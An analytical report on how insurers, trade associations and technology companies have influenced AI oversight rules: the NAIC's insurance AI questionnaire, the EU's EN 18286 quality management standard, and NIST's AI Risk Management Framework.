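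APCIA's request to limit Exhibit A to high-risk uses would have defeated the exhibit's purpose. Regulators use the exhibit to find out which systems exist before deciding which to ask more about. If insurers reported only the systems they considered high-risk, an examiner would have no way to spot one that an insurer had misjudged.

Among the accepted requests, removing the references to product and form reviews had the clearest practical effect. Insurers submit policy forms and rates to state regulators for review, and APCIA's David Snyder told the group that many states offer little confidentiality for rate filings. Examinations generally keep an insurer's answers confidential. Confining the questionnaire to examinations therefore protects insurers' trade secrets, but it also makes consumer groups less likely to see how a pricing model works. Several regulators supported the change because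 they thought the questions suited an examination better than a product review.

Some of the other edits matter less than they seem. For example, an examiner can still decide what to ask next if an insurer reports "about 50" models instead of 47.

A few of the requested wording changes matter more than they seem to. In the clause on earlier answers, ACLI wanted "should accept", which would have pressed regulators to accept answers up to a year old. Virginia's Dan Bumpus objected that a company's operations change quickly, and the group wrote "may accept". ACLI also asked for capital letters on "Adverse Consumer Outcome", because it is a defined term. Under that definition, a decision counts only if it harms a consumer "in a manner that violates" insurance standards. A wrongly delayed payment that violated none of those standards would not count, even though it would be an adverse outcome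 in the ordinary sense.

### Who decides what is "high risk"

The edit to Exhibit C looks like the industry's biggest success. It lets the insurers under examination decide which of their systems get the closest scrutiny. An insurer that rates its claims model as "moderate" risk can leave the model out of Exhibit C unless an examiner questions the rating.

But regulators had already chosen to let companies define which systems are high-risk before the first public comment period. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025), the law firm Mayer Brown's September 2025 summary of the first draft, described high-risk systems "as defined by the company". The CAI's comment made that choice explicit. Comparing only the November and December texts would therefore overstate the CAI's influence. Insurers may have influenced the original choice in private, but the minutes cannot show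 whether they did.

Version 5.0 still lets insurers set their own risk criteria, but it gives examiners a better way to check them. The new model inventory includes the insurer's rating of every model in the areas the regulator selects, so an examiner can see that a system that denies claims is rated "low" and ask why. The ratings must also reflect *inherent risk*, the risk before any safeguards. An insurer can no longer cite staff review of every denial as a reason to rate its claims model low-risk.

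The definition of inherent risk is weak, however, because it doesn't specify whose loss counts. It covers "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting", which is what an examiner of an insurer's finances cares about. If an insurer wrongly denies a $3,000 claim, the customer loses $3,000 but the insurer saves it. Version 5.0 also drops an earlier definition of the degree of potential harm to consumers, though Exhibit C still requires insurers to describe how a model might harm consumers. NAIC's *Summary of Changes* (2026) explains the new wording on inherent risk as a way to match the handbook for financial examiners. Nothing in that explanation suggests that insurers asked for the change.

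### Refused requests that returned

The text changed after the December meeting, and in several places version 5.0 is closer to what the industry wanted than to what regulators agreed that day.

An industry representative asked the group to delete the rows for legal compliance, services to insurance agents, and reserves from Exhibit A. All three rows remained after the meeting, but version 5.0 omits legal compliance and services to agents. NAMIC's Lindsey Stephani suggested that if the "Other" row had to stay, it should cover only an insurer's core practices. Regulators resisted this in December because problems might arise outside those practices. The row is now called "Other Insurance Practices", and a note limits it to operations that could directly affect consumers or materially affect the insurer's finances.

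NAMIC also wanted a sentence instructing insurers to state when they had already given the same information to a state regulator. The group declined to add it because the text already covered this. Version 5.0 contains the first half of NAMIC's sentence almost word for word. New instructions to "customize" each exhibit for examinations of limited scope also closely resemble NAMIC's request that regulators use only the relevant exhibits.

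ACLI wanted regulators to look only at AI's direct effects on consumers because indirect effects are hard to define. Eric Ellsworth, a consumer representative, opposed a firm distinction because the two overlap. The group put off the question, then agreed later in the meeting that a model has a direct effect if it "augments" or "automates" decisions about consumers. Version 5.0 defines augmenting as suggesting an answer to a human, and automating as working without human intervention. A third kind of system only "supports" a decision by providing information without suggesting what to do.

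This distinction grants part of what ACLI sought in its proposal on autonomy, which regulators rejected. For example, a program might summarise medical records for an employee who decides whether to offer life insurance. If it also recommends rejecting an applicant, the insurer counts it as having a direct effect on consumers. If it only writes the summary, the insurer counts it among its AI systems but not among the models with a direct effect. Yet a summary that leaves out an applicant's recovery from an illness could do as much damage as a bad recommendation. Imsirovic gave a similar example in August, and said that a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question such a system's output. Insurers would still have to report the program in Exhibit C if they rated it as high-risk.

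These matches do not prove that the industry's repeated requests caused the changes. Twelve states tested the questions between the two versions, and their examiners may have found the same rows useless or the same instructions missing. NAIC staff attribute several of the revisions to feedback from the pilot, which came from states as well as companies. The pilot also gave insurers another chance to comment, because the states surveyed participating companies about their experience. The first responses were incorporated into version 5.0 before the public saw it.

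The industry won several reductions in scope, but other changes went against what insurers had asked for, or at least gave them more to do. Insurers must now explain how they make AI decisions understandable and how they oversee vendors' systems. They must also report generative AI (such as chatbots) and AI agents separately from other models.

### Whether a pricing formula counts as AI

Much of the argument about scope concerned *generalised linear models*, or GLMs, which insurers use to set prices. A GLM is a statistical model that estimates how several factors together affect an outcome, such as the number of claims a driver will make in a year.

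Suppose a car insurer starts from a base rate of 0.04 claims a year. From past claims, it estimates that drivers under 25 make 1.8 times as many claims as older drivers, and that city drivers make 1.5 times as many as those in the countryside. The model multiplies these factors:

expected claims = 0.04 × 1.8 (if under 25) × 1.5 (if in a city)

A young city driver can expect 0.108 claims a year, and an older country driver 0.04. If the average claim costs $5,000, the insurer needs $540 a year from the first driver and $200 from the second to cover claims alone. Statisticians call the model "linear" because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum.

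Whether a generalized linear model (GLM) counts as AI depends on the definition. As with a neural network, the insurer learns the model's factors from data and uses them to make predictions about people who aren't in that data. But anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors, and insurers used such models long before they talked about AI. If GLMs count, an insurer with 40 GLMs and two neural networks has 42 "AI models", which makes it look like a much heavier user of AI than most people would consider it.

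Leaving GLMs out also has risks. If the higher factor for cities falls mainly on neighbourhoods where one ethnic group lives, the model can raise that group's premiums without using data on ethnicity. A regulator who asked only about the two neural networks would miss this, even though the GLM's simple formula makes the problem easier to find.

At the December meeting, Stephani said the questionnaire had previously excluded generalised linear models (GLMs) and asked the group to reconsider their inclusion. The minutes record no decision. Regulators identified unclear definitions as a problem during the pilot, according to the papers for a July meeting (NAIC, 2026). Actuarial organisations discussed GLMs with the working group at that meeting.

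Version 5.0 includes GLMs in the questionnaire. It describes them as a machine learning technique that is "not without risk of causing unfair discrimination" and needs effective governance. But insurers now count GLMs separately from other models, so the company in the example would report 40 GLMs and two other models. NAIC staff expect that regulators may ask fewer follow-up questions when they see that a company uses only one type of model.

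This seems a sensible compromise. NAMIC did not get the exclusion it wanted, and regulators learn how many GLMs affect consumers. But if examiners routinely stop after seeing that an insurer has only GLMs, those models will get little more scrutiny than under an exclusion.

### The size of a material effect

In Exhibit A, insurers count only models whose financial effects are *material*, meaning large enough to change an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. In December, the group intended to rely on each company's assessment of materiality. In version 5.0, regulators can set the threshold themselves or accept the company's threshold if the company explains the figure.

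The choice could determine which models an insurer counts. Suppose an error in a model that estimates future claims could cost an insurer $6 million. The insurer would not count the model if it set its own threshold at $10 million, but would have to if the regulator set the threshold at $5 million. A regulator who accepts the higher threshold at least knows what it is and can compare it with those of similar companies.

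The dollar threshold does not apply to the columns on consumers. The CAI had asked for the word "material" in every column of Exhibit A, which could have let an insurer leave out a model that harmed only a few customers. In Version 5.0, the regulators used the word only for financial effects, so any model with a direct effect on consumers counts.

### The dispute over the pilot

InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* lists the main complaints in the eight trade associations' joint letter about the pilot. The associations objected that regulators could choose whether to take part but companies could not, that the pilot had no defined duration, and that the same questionnaire could be used to examine both an insurer's finances and its treatment of customers. They also objected that companies might be penalized for what their answers revealed, and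 that the pilot might begin before companies could comment on the final text.

The regulators kept a single questionnaire for both kinds of examination, arguing that the two kinds of risk are hard to separate and that states lacked the staff to develop two tools. They responded more to comments on the timetable. The pilot plan in NAIC (2026) scheduled public sessions on the main exhibits for February and the pilot for March to September. Those sessions mattered because, according to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2025), the December meeting had ended before the group could discuss Exhibits B, C and D in detail.

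The request for protection from penalties was harder to settle. A company that expects punishment for an honest answer may give a vague one, which would make the pilot less useful. But if a pilot answer revealed that a claims model had underpaid 2,000 customers, full protection would prevent the regulator from penalising the underpayments. Barbara Richardson of Arizona agreed that companies should be free to decline but objected to a general amnesty. She suggested limiting any protection to problems strictly related to the questionnaire itself. The minutes do not record a decision on either point.

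### One consumer representative in the discussion

Ellsworth is the only consumer representative identified in the minutes as speaking on 7 December. He asked why the list of relevant laws did not mention unfair discrimination. Amanda Theisen of Iowa replied that the reference to unfair trade practices already covered it, and the group left the list unchanged. When insurers asked to remove consumer complaints from the introduction to Exhibit A, Ellsworth suggested considering them under governance. The group moved them to Exhibit B, and version 5.0 requires insurers to explain whether they identify, track and address complaints about AI systems. But the regulators had already planned this, so it is weak evidence that he influenced the text.

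He also hoped that Exhibit A would encourage insurers to think about serious effects on consumers before an examiner asked about them. As in most of his contributions, he was commenting on the exhibit's purpose rather than proposing wording.

The meeting's format favoured people who brought specific wording. The group worked through a chart of proposed edits, and most of those it discussed came from trade associations. ACLI (2025) was a marked-up copy, so the group could accept or refuse each edit. A consumer advocate who thought the questionnaire should require more information about discrimination would have had to draft specific wording by the deadline to get that concern onto the agenda in the same way. At the end of the meeting Diana Sherman of Pennsylvania, standing in for the chair, asked for future comments as marked-up text too. This format makes editing faster and influence easier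 to trace, but it takes drafting experience that associations are more likely to have.

Regulators could reduce this disadvantage with fairly little effort by having NAIC staff turn a consumer group's general objection into proposed wording and put it in the same chart as the industry's edits.

### Regulators who move to industry jobs

Some critics of insurance regulation suspect that the prospect of industry jobs also influences regulators. A regulator who hopes to join an insurer or a trade association may avoid offending a future employer, and comment letters and meeting minutes would not reveal this motive.

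Defenders reply that regulators need people who understand how insurers work, and that banning moves between regulators and insurers would make those people harder to recruit. A reputation for tough examinations may help a regulator's later career, because insurers that want to stay out of trouble have good reason to hire someone who knows what examiners check.

The December minutes show regulators from several states rejecting major requests from ACLI and APCIA in front of the associations' representatives. This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, but much weaker evidence against a subtler version, in which a regulator never proposes a demanding question.

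The NAIC names the regulators who argue for or against an edit, so researchers could compare the positions of those who later joined the industry with the positions of those who did not. They would have to allow for the fact that insurers may hire regulators who already agreed with them. The comparison would also leave out regulators who stayed silent.

### The 2023 model bulletin

Both sides in December relied on an older NAIC document, the model bulletin on AI that the NAIC adopted in December 2023. A model bulletin is a notice that each state's insurance department can issue to the insurers it supervises. *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (Hilton, 2023) describes some "last-minute wrangling" over the word "bias" in the final discussion.

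ACLI argued that the questionnaire should leave out financial risk because the bulletin concerns outcomes for consumers. Regulators cited the same bulletin against ACLI's proposal to exclude systems that do not act autonomously. Bumpus pointed out that the bulletin defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy, and Jamie Walker of Texas did not want the questionnaire to introduce a different definition. The bulletin's definition thus helped determine which systems insurers would have to report two years later. A company that wants to influence an examination questionnaire may therefore do best to start by trying to influence the definitions in an earlier document.

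Consumer advocates were disappointed that the bulletin omitted parts of the NAIC's earlier AI principles that dealt with discrimination, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner and a vice chair of the working group, defended a gradual approach. He said that the bulletin rests mainly on governance principles, and that together with the questionnaire it would help regulators understand what insurers are doing before deciding on further rules.

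That order of work is reasonable if the questionnaire produces information that regulators can use to write those rules, but it may produce little usable information about testing. In Exhibit C, insurers have to discuss how they test a model for accuracy and unfair discrimination, but they choose the method. One insurer may compare average prices between groups while another compares how often it wrongly denies claims. Regulators could learn a lot about each company from these answers and still be unable to tell which one treats its customers more fairly.

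An insurer can test a model bought from a vendor only as far as the vendor allows. Under the questionnaire's definition, which NAIC staff based on the bulletin, an AI programme "may" include oversight of third parties. Version 5.0 adds a question about how the insurer governs, monitors and tests vendors' systems. Imsirovic warned, however, that insurers can struggle to negotiate contracts that give them testing rights and notice of important updates. An insurer may have to answer that it relies on the vendor's own tests.

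Another NAIC group has proposed a way to reach vendors directly, by having companies register with regulators if insurers use their data or models in operations that directly affect consumers. Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that the group was considering industry comments that might narrow the registration requirements and the circumstances that trigger them. A narrower scheme would leave regulators more reliant on what insurers can find out about the models they buy.

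## The European dispute over quality management and the meaning of risk

JTC 21 has no public record like the NAIC's, so influence on European AI standards is harder to trace. The best-documented dispute concerns the AI Act's quality management rule. Large technology companies reportedly wanted to satisfy it with an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21 instead wrote a separate European standard, EN 18286, which now has legal effect.

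### A ready-made standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures and clear responsibilities for designing, testing and monitoring their products. For example, a vendor of hiring software has to decide who tests a new version, who can stop its release, and who tells the authorities if it causes serious harm.

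ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, seven months after the Commission first asked for standards to support the Act. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, and companies can pay an auditor to certify that they follow it. A certified company would save a lot of work if the same procedures also satisfied Article 17.

JTC 21 had a formal reason to consider the international text first. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the European standards bodies have agreed to give "appropriate priority" to cooperation with ISO, provided that international standards meet European legal and market requirements. The dispute was about whether ISO/IEC 42001 met those requirements.

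Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, told the Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act deals with products. A vendor may train its staff well and review its management every year, yet release a hiring tool that nobody has tested on older applicants.

Under the Commission's usual checklist, harmonised standards should also set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. No quality management standard can fully meet that criterion, because Article 17 itself regulates how providers organise their work. But such standards can differ in how closely they tie procedures to each product.

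### Two meanings of risk

ISO's general guide to risk management, ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Commission explained in a written reply to Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition concerns "organisational risk", while the Act's concerns risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

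The difference could change a vendor's decision. Suppose its hiring software rejects 40% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, as in the earlier example. If 10,000 qualified women apply through it each year, it rejects 2,000 more of them than it would at the men's rate. Fixing the software would cost the vendor €500,000 in engineering and €300,000 in lost profit from a late launch. The vendor estimates a 5% chance of losing a €4 million lawsuit, an expected loss of €200,000.

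If the vendor's only objective is profit, it should leave the software alone, since the repair costs €800,000 and avoids an expected loss of €200,000. Under the Act's definition, the vendor has to consider how likely the software is to reject qualified women and how badly this harms them. The profit from an early launch doesn't reduce that risk. If rejected applicants became less likely to sue, the organisational risk would fall, but the risk to applicants would stay the same.

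An anonymous expert who worked on both the international and the European standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". This is a fair account of what the definition allows, but ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess what its AI systems could do to individuals and societies, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. Each organisation still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a vendor that made equal treatment one of its objectives might well repair the software, while another could record the harm and launch anyway.

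The Act's definition establishes whose harm counts, but not how much harm is acceptable. The European draft on risk management also lets the provider set that limit. A vendor that kept the 20-point gap would have to defend it in terms of harm to applicants, which is harder than citing profit, but the vendor would not break any numerical limit in the draft.

ISO's definition of risk mattered beyond quality management. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones, which are expected to use the same definition. The same anonymous expert said nobody had challenged it in the international committee until the European work showed what it would mean in a regulation. It is therefore unlikely that companies devised the definition to weaken the AI Act, especially as ISO had used it for general management since 2009, long before the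 Commission proposed the Act.

### Who wanted ISO/IEC 42001

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Marta Janczarski of Microsoft edited ISO/IEC 42001 in the international AI committee and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. A vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the international committee. The anonymous expert described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the international standard for Article 17.

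The overlap between editors is well documented but does not show who won the argument. Someone who knows the international text well is an obvious choice to help compare it with the Act, but may also be slow to see the text's faults. Small Business Standards, not Microsoft, held the post of convenor in the working group. The *Artificial intelligence* page of StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that supports experts in standards work, lists Christian Grafenauer, one of the programme's fellows, as a convenor for the standard.

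The evidence for the "push" is weaker because it comes from one unnamed person, who did not say which companies argued for the standard or what they proposed. Hallensleben confirmed on the record that the standard was a poor fit, but the Observatory does not quote him on who had promoted it.

According to the anonymous expert, JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, matching the international standard where possible and departing from it where necessary. The Commission separately assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and told the Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had already concluded in 2023 that important parts of the international work did not fully match the Act.

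The national bodies still voted to adopt the international standard as an ordinary European standard. Companies can follow it and advertise their certificates, but doing so gives them no presumption of conformity with the Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory estimates that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. It gives no dates for the delay and cites no committee document, so the estimate probably rests on its interviews. Some interviewees suggested that large companies caused such delays on purpose, to keep the work at the international level.

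### What the European standard kept and changed

CEN-CENELEC's draft for public comment, *prEN 18286* (2025), keeps much of the international vocabulary. Of its 30 definitions of management system terms, 15 come from the template ISO uses for all its management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. An annex comparing the draft with ISO/IEC 42001 should help companies certified to that standard reuse their work.

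Some of the draft's small edits to borrowed definitions change their meaning considerably. ISO defines quality as the degree to which a product or service meets requirements, which can include customers' expectations. The draft deletes "degree" and limits the requirements to regulatory ones, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Under this definition, an employer's satisfaction with software that shortlists candidates in seconds doesn't make up for a breach of the Act.

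The draft also separates the two kinds of risk. One clause covers risks to the functioning of the management system, such as a key tester leaving with nobody to take over. Another, in the part on making the product, covers actions to address risks from the AI system. A company can still manage its organisational risks, but it can't treat doing so as a substitute for protecting applicants.

Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a presentation for the British standards body BSI, compare the European standard with ISO/IEC 42001. They find a high overlap in leadership, planning, staff support and internal review. The main differences concern individual products and the Act's specific duties:

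| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | How the organisation manages AI | Whether each AI system covered complies with the Act |
| Design and testing | Rules for processes, with controls the organisation selects | Requirements for each system |
| Data management | Controls the organisation selects | Required procedures |
| Monitoring after release | Review of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of systems in use |
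| Serious incidents | Nothing specific to the Act | Procedures for reporting them |
| Contact with authorities | Nothing specific to the Act | Procedures for communication |

BSI sells training and certification, so it benefits if companies with one certificate decide they need another. The presentation also wrongly states that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need an outside assessment, when the Act lets most providers assess themselves. But its comparison of the two texts fits the Commission's objection that they have different purposes.

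EN 18286 is more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001 in these respects, but it still leaves important choices to the provider. In the October 2025 draft, providers set their own measurable quality objectives. An annex explains how to consult people about fundamental rights, but it is "informative", so it contains guidance but no requirements. The draft also leaves detailed rules on risk management, data and accuracy to other standards, most of which JTC 21 has not finished.

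### From the draft to the Official Journal

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | The working group unanimously agrees on a draft |
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens |
| January 2026 | Enquiry closes without enough support |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard takes effect as a harmonised standard |

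Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives the date of the enquiry, and iTeh's *Artificial intelligence*, a page in a standards catalogue, gives the date of the vote. After the enquiry failed, the drafters had to revise the text before the formal vote.

The revision shifted the standard's scope towards high-risk systems. The October draft was for organisations that provide AI systems, whether high-risk or not. StandICT.eu's summary of the final version adds that the standard is "primarily intended" for providers of high-risk systems. This matches the Act, since Article 17 applies only to those providers, but it makes the standard less relevant to other companies. Naderi and colleagues found that about 16% of its clauses lose their purpose when a provider has no high-risk system. CEN-CENELEC has not published who asked for the change, so it is unclear whether companies wanted a narrower standard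 or national authorities wanted a clearer one.

ANEC, the consumer organisation, welcomed the result. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection. ANEC's support is some evidence that companies did not simply write the text for themselves, although ANEC had a reason to be pleased with a standard it helped to write.

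The Official Journal now cites EN 18286, through a legal act that Digital Policy Alert identifies as Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The scope of the presumption of conformity is less clear. In its June 2025 request for standards, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which do not include the quality management duty in Article 17. But in its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission discussed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption for Article 17. These statements are hard to reconcile, and a company accused of breaching Article 17 might have to argue about which is right.

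### The October 2025 attempt to speed up

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC set up the small drafting group and allowed drafts to skip the formal vote so that the main AI standards would be available by the end of 2026. EN 18286 was probably not among the group's six delayed drafts, because its working group had already agreed on a text and CEN-CENELEC was preparing to open the enquiry.

The experts who objected to the small group had good reason to worry. In a working group, an expert can question a sentence as soon as someone proposes it. Under the new arrangement, most experts would see a nearly finished text and have one chance to comment, after the small group had made compromises it might not want to reopen.

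CEN-CENELEC replied that the boards had consulted the recognised interest groups, and that the small group would only consolidate drafts that the working groups and the public could still review. That defends the small group reasonably well, but is weaker as a defence of skipping the vote. A national body might support most of a draft but object to one clause, such as a weak rule on testing for bias. It can vote no and perhaps delay the whole standard, or vote yes and, if the enquiry succeeds, wait for the next version to have its comment considered. A revision and a second vote give it a better chance of fixing the clause.

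EN 18286, the first AI standard to reach an enquiry after the decision, did not use the shortcut. Its enquiry failed, so the drafters went back to the comments and the national bodies voted again. It was adopted about six months after the enquiry closed. The episode shows that national bodies were willing to refuse a draft even when the Commission and many companies wanted it quickly.

Despite the acceleration, no other harmonised standard was finished by 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Less than three months remained to meet the boards' target.

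### The new dates for high-risk systems

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, education and credit by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original 2026 deadline.

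The regulation's stated reasons include late standards, late common specifications and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the rules. Some of this was outside the standards bodies' control. The Commission had told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, but did not plan to write common specifications at that stage. It considered issuing guidance to fill the gaps.

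The postponement can keep some systems exempt long after the new dates. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The amending regulation clarifies that this exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells its hiring software to a private employer in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version in 2029. Most vendors will want to improve their products, which limits the benefit, but the extra 16 months let more systems qualify.

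The same regulation lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option the Act had originally offered only to microenterprises. Many of the companies that found ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 too expensive may therefore not have to follow the full standard.

### Was the delay deliberate?

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 cannot explain the postponement by itself. Companies had supposedly delayed the committee's work on quality management by a year, yet the quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to be finished. If the working group had started a year earlier and everything else had taken the same time, EN 18286 would have been ready in October 2025, but the standards on risk management, data and accuracy would still have been missing in August 2026.

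The argument over the definition of risk may also have slowed those other standards, since it concerned the whole committee. Nobody has published an estimate of any delay it caused.

The delay has good explanations other than strategy. The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal, and amended that request in June 2025. Drafters were therefore writing standards to support a law whose wording was still changing. They also had to write harmonised standards on fundamental rights for the first time. Companies that had invested in ISO/IEC 42001 had an honest reason to prefer one management system to two, even if they were wrong to think that the standard satisfied the Act.

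A deliberate delay would also have been risky, because companies could not be sure that legislators would move the August 2026 date. If the date stood, a late standard meant that companies might have to comply without a presumption of conformity. Large companies might have gained an advantage over smaller competitors, because they could better afford the lawyers and consultants this would require. By January 2025, about 18 months before the postponement became law, JTC 21 had agreed to depart from ISO/IEC 42001.

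The interviewees' theory is more plausible, because it does not assume that anyone predicted the postponement. If the European work ran late, companies might have hoped that the Commission would save time by accepting the finished international standard. The Commission did not accept it, even as its own deadline approached. This limited industry's influence on the point where the international standard differed most from the Act.

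Companies may have had more influence on how the committee spent its time. Everyone else had to compare ISO/IEC 42001 with the Act, and its critics had to explain what was wrong with it before they could write an alternative. A company with full-time standards staff can afford another year of these meetings, but a consumer group with one expert may have to miss the work on risk management or data to attend them.

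The committee's minutes could help distinguish deliberate delay from honest disagreement. If the same companies kept reopening settled questions, that would support the interviewees' suspicion. If the objections changed with the Act's wording, the delay would look more like a normal result of writing standards for an unfinished law.

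## Industry comments on NIST's AI guidance

Outsiders can compare the changes a company requested to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with the next version, which they can't do for JTC 21's standards. But NIST staff did not have to explain their choices, so a close match in wording is usually the best available evidence of influence.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists things an organisation should do to manage the risks of its AI systems, grouped under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, item 2.11 under "measure" recommends that organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. Amazon, Google and Microsoft commented on the second draft, from August 2022, as did civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*.

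### Amazon's wording

The clearest matches involve Amazon Web Services (2022), Amazon's cloud computing business, which sent NIST replacement paragraphs for many parts of the draft. The table compares its requests with NIST's second draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), and final text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

| Subject | Second draft | Amazon's request | Version 1.0 |
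|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | AI can make them worse | Add that this happens "without proper controls", and that with controls AI can "fix" them | Adds both points, but AI can "mitigate and manage" them |
| Features of trustworthy AI | A closed list | Open the list, and add that developers must balance the features for each use | An open list, balanced according to "context of use" |
| Bias | AI can spread it "far beyond the traditional discriminatory practices" | Remove language with "an alarmist tone" | AI can "potentially increase the speed and scale of biases" |
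| Developers and deployers | No comparison of their views of risk | Explain that their views differ, and make the deployer responsible for a trustworthy system | Their views differ, but they share responsibility |
| Low-risk systems | Lower priority | Add that some measurements may not be worth their cost | No such statement |

The matches in the first and fourth rows are unlikely to be coincidences. The phrase "proper controls" was not in that passage of the second draft, and NIST's example of a developer "who makes AI software available, such as pre-trained models" repeats Amazon's words exactly. Another commenter may have proposed the same text, so the matches do not prove that NIST made the edits because of Amazon. They are still much stronger evidence of Amazon's influence than a general similarity of views would be.

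The most valuable request was probably Amazon's, about responsibility. If an employer built a hiring tool on a model rented from a cloud company, and the tool gave women's applications lower scores, Amazon's wording would have made the employer responsible for making the tool trustworthy. NIST accepted Amazon's description of how the two companies' positions differ but rejected its conclusion. NIST also added a warning that deployers may not recognise the risks of their particular use.

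Most of the edits NIST accepted changed the tone more than the recommendations, but the edits on balancing trade-offs were more substantive. In the second draft, NIST wrote that trustworthy systems should achieve "a high degree of control over risk" while performing well. Amazon wanted organisations to weigh control over risk against other considerations. NIST replaced the sentence with a recommendation for "balancing tradeoffs". This makes it easier for a vendor to present weak protection against one risk as a trade-off for something else. But the draft had already mentioned trade-offs, and NIST kept a sentence describing "highly secure but unfair systems" as undesirable, despite Amazon's objection that such a system might be perfectly acceptable in a video game.

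### Psychological harm

A comment from one company seems to have broadened NIST's definition of safety. The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, from March 2022, illustrated safety with examples from factories and roads. Chris McClean of Avanade, a technology consultancy, commented that the passage seemed to leave out mental health. In the second draft, NIST wrote that AI systems should not "cause physical or psychological harm".

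NIST's draft definition of safety included a reference to psychological harm inside a quotation from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723. Amazon Web Services pointed out that the standard did not contain those words, and NIST deleted them. The final definition covers danger to "human life, health, property, or the environment", so readers have to decide whether "health" includes mental health. Their interpretation could determine what a company tests when it offers a chatbot to lonely teenagers.

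Amazon was right that the quotation was inaccurate, but NIST could have corrected it without narrowing the definition by moving "psychological harm" outside the quotation marks. A diagram elsewhere in version 1.0 still lists psychological safety among the things AI can harm. The edit was probably both a factual correction and a weakening of the text, and a researcher could reasonably classify it as either.

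### Duties towards third parties

An organisation that uses another company's model may not know how that company measured its risks. NIST described this problem in the second draft, but referred only to "metrics or methodologies". McClean suggested specifying *risk* metrics and methodologies, and NIST did so in version 1.0. It also accepted, or independently arrived at, several of his other corrections. For example, it removed "new markets" from a list of things an organisation could expect to identify by studying how its AI systems would be used. But it kept the term "privacy-enhanced", which McClean thought sounded like "a marketing slogan".

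These corrections support the argument that companies' practical knowledge can improve a text. They made the framework clearer without obviously reducing what it expects of anyone. In the same passage, NIST added that all parties should manage risk in the systems they develop, deploy or use, which makes it harder for a company to leave all risk management to its supplier.

Another addition helps one industry and may hurt another. In the second draft, NIST recommended policies on third-party risks, and in version 1.0 it specified that these include the risk of infringing someone's intellectual property. An obvious candidate for the source is RIAA, the trade association for US music labels, which sent NIST *Comments of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2022). Music labels benefit if AI developers have to consider copyright. But the letter and the shared interest don't show that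 RIAA influenced the text, since publishers, film studios or NIST's own lawyers could have had the same idea.

Groups outside industry also seem to have changed the text. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, credited NIST with acting on feedback about the initial draft (ACLU 2022). In its *Comment to NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked NIST to include the environment when describing the people and interests that AI affects, and to mention environmental assessment in the framework's main list. NIST added "the environment and the planet" to the description. The final text also matches the second request, but the second draft already recommended such an assessment, so the match is not evidence of influence.

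### Risk tolerance

NIST never specified how much risk is acceptable. Its initial draft discussed "risk thresholds", values that trigger a response when a system crosses them. McClean objected that NIST had confused thresholds with the measurements they apply to. For example, a company might count the customers each day who get so annoyed with its chatbot that they ask for a human. That count is the measurement. The threshold could be 20, at which point a manager reviews the chatbot. In the second draft, NIST replaced thresholds with "risk tolerance", an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. This removed the confusion, but it also removed an explanation of how a measurement can lead to a required response.

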